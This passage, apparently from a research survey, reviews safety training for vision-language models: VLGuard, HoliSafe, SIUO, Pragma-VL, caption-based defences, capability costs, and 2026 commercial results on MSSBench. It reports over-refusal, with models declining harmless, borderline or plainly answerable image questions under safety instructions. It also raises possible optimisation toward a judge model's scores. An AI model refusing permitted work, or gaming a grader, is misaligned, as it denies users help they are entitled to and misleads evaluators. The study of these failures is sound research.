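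Text-only training matches training with pictures on the older tests, but training with pictures does better on VLSBench in both models. Even the best method still leaves almost two-thirds of LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe there, so including pictures doesn't close the gap for that model.

Text-only training worked much better on Qwen2-VL than Hu and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Fine-tuning on text raised the model's share of safe answers by 54 points, 83% of the gain from fine-tuning with pictures. Most of the safe answers were warnings, so the model hadn't simply begun to refuse everything. The choice of model mattered more than the data, since Qwen2-VL trained on text did three times as well as LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned with pictures. The text and picture training also used different examples, so the pictures may not account for all of the remaining difference between the two kinds of training.

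GPT-4o had also filtered the pairs and had accepted every one as harmful, yet when it answered the questions, only 21.4% of its answers were safe by its own later judgement. It could evidently recognise most of these dangers when a prompt told it to look for them. This fits the view that models often recognise harm but fail to act on it, although the people who reviewed the pairs may have caught some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

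### From VLGuard to HoliSafe

VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues describe as the first public safety dataset of this kind, has a small training set of 2,000 pictures, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmful picture comes with one instruction and an answer that explains why the picture is unsafe. Each harmless picture comes with two instructions, one harmless and one harmful, so there are about 3,000 examples in total. Developers can mix these into the usual visual training or train on them afterwards, together with some ordinary examples that keep the model from refusing too much.

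VLGuard cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench from 60.2% to 10.2% in Lee and colleagues' tests, but the same model gave safe answers to only 21.3% of VLSBench. HoliSafe helps explain the difference because it reports results separately for each combination of harmful and harmless pictures and text.

Lee and colleagues collected 6,689 pictures, about two-thirds of them real and the rest generated. GPT-4o wrote the instructions and answers, producing 14,246 examples, 10,215 of them for training. The examples cover five combinations of picture, question and answer. Four call for a refusal, and the fifth, in which all three parts are harmless, measures over-refusal. The table gives unsafe rates for the four that call for a refusal, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

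| Unsafe rate (%) | Only the words harmful | Words and picture harmful | Only the picture harmful | Harmful only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.9 | 78.6 | 70.9 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard | 27.8 | 20.2 | 63.7 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with HoliSafe | 0.7 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 | 32.7 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with HoliSafe | 1.2 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

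VLGuard lowered the unsafe rate by 48 to 58 points when the words were harmful, but by only 7 points when the harm was in the picture alone. Nearly half of its training pictures are harmful, so training on such pictures wasn't enough to make the model refuse harmlessly worded questions about them. The model may have learned mostly from the harmful instructions, which are an easier cue to follow.

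In Lee and colleagues' results, unsafe pictures are a greater weakness than unsafe text in models that have learned to refuse harmful words, such as Qwen2.5-VL and the version of LLaVA trained on VLGuard. They write that this is true of every kind of model, but the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers nearly everything, had its lowest unsafe rate when only the picture was harmful. This contrast suggests that safety training improved the other models' refusal of words faster than their refusal of pictures.

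Training on HoliSafe helped with every combination, including the two in which the words are harmless. Part of this gain comes from practice on similar material, because the training and test examples are from the same collection. But the trained LLaVA also did much better on other researchers' tests. On VLSBench, its share of safe answers rose from 6.6% to 69.8%, more than three times the share with VLGuard.

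It is unclear which part of the method produced the improvement. HoliSafe has over three times as many training examples as VLGuard and covers more combinations. Lee and colleagues also added a small classifier, the visual guard module, which pools the hidden states of the visual tokens at the backbone's last layer and predicts what kind of harm the picture shows. They varied the module's size and the amount of ordinary training data, but those tests don't separate the module's effect from that of the HoliSafe examples.

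HoliSafe also has a text cue. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, ran 14 open models on pairs of HoliSafe requests that share a picture, one safe and one unsafe. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen unsafe request a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. The median model did so 83% of the time without the picture and about 80% with it. That is reasonable for openly harmful requests, which should look risky even without the picture. But it means that an average over all the combinations is a poor measure of how well a model uses pictures.

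### Harm that neither the picture nor the question contains

For most of the models in HoliSafe, the hardest combination is a picture and a question that are each harmless but dangerous together. Barrios and Barrios give the example of someone asking for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. Advice about shutter speed is a good answer if the attached photograph was taken from above a rail yard, but if it was taken from the track, a good answer starts by telling the person to get off the track.

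*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such cases, and names three abilities that a model needs for them: integrating picture and text, knowledge, and reasoning. In the train example, the model has to connect the camera's position with the user's plan, draw on the fact that railway tracks are dangerous, and infer that the user is at risk. None of the visual tokens needs to resemble a word like "weapon" or "fraud", so a defence that looks for harmful concepts in a picture has nothing to find. A refusal would also be a poor answer, because it wouldn't warn the user.

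Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, trained models for this kind of judgement in three stages. They began with the vision encoder, which they trained to give similar vectors to pictures with the same level of risk. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for picture $i$ and $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures in the batch with the same risk label. It works like CLIP's contrastive loss, except that it matches pictures by severity instead of matching each picture with its caption. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on safety questions, including direct ones such as "What is the potential harm in this image?"

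The last stage is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the question. GPT-4o rated example answers from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose how much weight to give each. Suppose one answer gives only camera settings and scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while another adds a warning and scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If only helpfulness counts, the first answer scores higher, 2 to 1. If both count equally, the answer with the warning scores higher, 1.5 to 0.5. A reward model learned to predict these weighted scores, and the vision-language model then learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

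| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | SIUO, safe | SIUO, effective | MSSBench, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 92.2 | 36.5 |
| Encoder training only | 33.3 | 94.4 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 40.1 | 89.5 | 42.9 |
| Encoder training and fine-tuning | 48.8 | 88.6 | 43.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.9 | 94.6 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 61.9 | 92.3 | 51.2 |
| All three | 63.5 | 95.2 | 55.9 |

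MSSBench, the source of the train example, tests whether a model notices dangers that depend on the scene. On SIUO, the full method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 14.4% to 55.4%, and its share of effective answers, meaning those that do more than simply refuse, from 90.4% to 94.0%. The models therefore became safer without relying on simple refusals. However, more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's answers on SIUO remained unsafe.

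Wen and colleagues blame much of the original problem on the encoder, which they think can hardly detect risk. Their results barely support that explanation on SIUO. Reinforcement learning alone produced 85% of the total gain, while encoder training alone produced none. Several of the percentages match fractions of 167 exactly, so the test probably has about that many questions. If so, adding encoder training to the other two stages made only about three more answers safe. The small effect is unsurprising, because the encoder's training loss sorts pictures by how risky they are on their own, and SIUO's pictures are risky only in combination with certain questions.

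GPT-4o scored both the training answers and the final ones, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o scores highly. Human ratings of a sample of the answers would show how much.

### Changing the input instead of the model

Some defences change the model's input rather than its weights. Hu and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding a written safety instruction to the request. On 500 VLSBench pairs, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%, more than any of their training methods achieved in that model. As with the video prompt in *V-DEAL*, the gain suggests that the picture's meaning often reaches the backbone without the model using it, even in an old model. Both tests contained only harmful material, so neither measures how often such an instruction would worsen the answers to harmless requests.

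ECSO, Gou and colleagues' captioning defence, assumes instead that harmful meaning is lost or loses its effect in visual form, and that putting it into words restores its effect. Hu and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea on 200 VLSBench pairs and included two text-only language models.

| Safe answers (%) | Question alone | Question and picture | Question and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
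| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.5 | 16.0 | 22.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | 13.5 | – | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (text only) | 20.5 | – | 33.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are safer with captions than with pictures. Qwen2-VL is safer with captions, but InternVL2.5 is not, and with 200 pairs neither difference is large enough to be certain.

Even with a caption, the text-only models gave unsafe answers 66.5% to 78% of the time. They have no vision encoder, projector or visual tokens, so neither a modality gap nor poor translation by a projector can explain their failures. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail. Where the caption included it, the models failed to connect it with the bland question that followed, which would make part of the "visual" safety gap a weakness in text as well. ECSO generates its captions based on the question, so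 they may lose fewer details than the captions in this test.

### What safer answers cost

Zong and colleagues say in their title that safety fine-tuning comes at "almost no cost", but the cost varies a lot between models. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B with pictures, its score on MM-Vet fell from 53.8 to 30.3. Its score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, fell from 57.7 to 50.7, so the loss isn't just a matter of shorter or plainer answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost four points on MM-Vet and none on MMStar. (Text-only unlearning did far more damage in the same study, leaving LLaVA-1.5 with repetitive output and a score of zero on MM-Vet.)

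Papers on more recent methods report smaller losses. HoliSafe training changed the average score on four ability tests by between −1.2 and +0.3 points across six models. Ding et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, trained InternVL2.5-8B on safety questions about several pictures at once, and its average accuracy on five general tests rose by 0.83%.

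Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, a problem that general ability tests mostly miss. With HoliSafe training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 1.3% of harmless requests, slightly fewer than before, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.1%, up from 0.6%. These rates are low, but they depend on the mix of training data. When Lee and colleagues used no ordinary examples, LLaVA's average unsafe rate was 10.4% and it refused 1.0% of harmless requests, measured by counting refusal phrases. With 15,000 ordinary examples, refusals fell to 0.1% but the unsafe rate rose to 19.2%.

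The trade-off is much steeper for borderline requests, which sound risky but deserve an answer. Palaskar et al. (2026), in *VLSU*, reworded the instructions for Gemini 1.5, which cut its refusals of borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4% but also cut its refusals of unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%. The new instructions mostly made the model more willing to answer in general and did little to help it tell borderline content from unsafe content.

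A better response to many such requests is a safe completion, which helps with the legitimate part and leaves out or warns about the rest. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested 18 models on this, and the best gave a safe completion only 12.9% of the time. The models usually either refused too much or risked giving harmful content. The developer's approach to safety training mattered more than the size of the model. Harmless noise in a picture could also change how a model responded, which suggests that a model's decision to refuse or answer is unstable.

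A model that declines too often may have lost access to the picture, or it may still have the information and not use it. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examines this with questions whose answers are clear from the picture. Adding a safety instruction made every model in the study decline more of them. The researchers then measured how strongly the picture influenced each layer of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision, with and without the instruction. They see a mismatch between the models' ability to process the picture and their "willingness to express that information". On this reading, over-refusal is the reverse of the failure on VLSBench, because the model processes a harmless picture correctly and declines anyway. But a picture can influence a layer without the layer holding the right answer, so recovering that answer from the hidden states of a model that has just declined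 would be more convincing.

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *EviSafe* that researchers shouldn't judge safety by final answers alone, because a model may refuse out of caution, in response to a keyword, or because it understands the danger. Their benchmark has 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions, with changes to the evidence that makes a request safe or dangerous. If a model refuses because of a knife in the picture, it should stop refusing when the knife is removed. A model that refuses both versions has not shown that it understood the danger.

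### Commercial models in 2026

The commercial models in the VLSBench and HoliSafe studies, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Barrios and Barrios tested seven newer models on 1,200 MSSBench cases. Each case pairs a question with a safe or unsafe version of a scene, and the model has to label it. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 88.4% of cases correctly, including 82.5% of the unsafe ones. Muse Spark 1.3 reached 81.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 79.2%.

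These cases also have a leak, because the unsafe pictures tend to be larger. A rule that calls a picture unsafe if either side is longer than 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat it. To remove this cue, Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs on which the rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on them, Muse Spark 81.8% and DeepSeek 79.5%. These scores are close to the original ones, which suggests that the three models had been judging the scenes rather than the size of the pictures.

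Labelling a scene when asked is still easier than noticing the danger unprompted. For the photographs of trains, Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the view from above and 26.9% for the view from the track. LFM2.5-VL-3B, another small model, put it at 1.8% and 70.4%. Both models therefore rated the view from the track as more dangerous. But when Barrios and Barrios sent the question without a safety instruction, both recommended camera settings and neither mentioned the track. More generally, the two open models that ranked these scenes best gave answers that differed little between safe and unsafe scenes, according to three other models that judged the answers blind.
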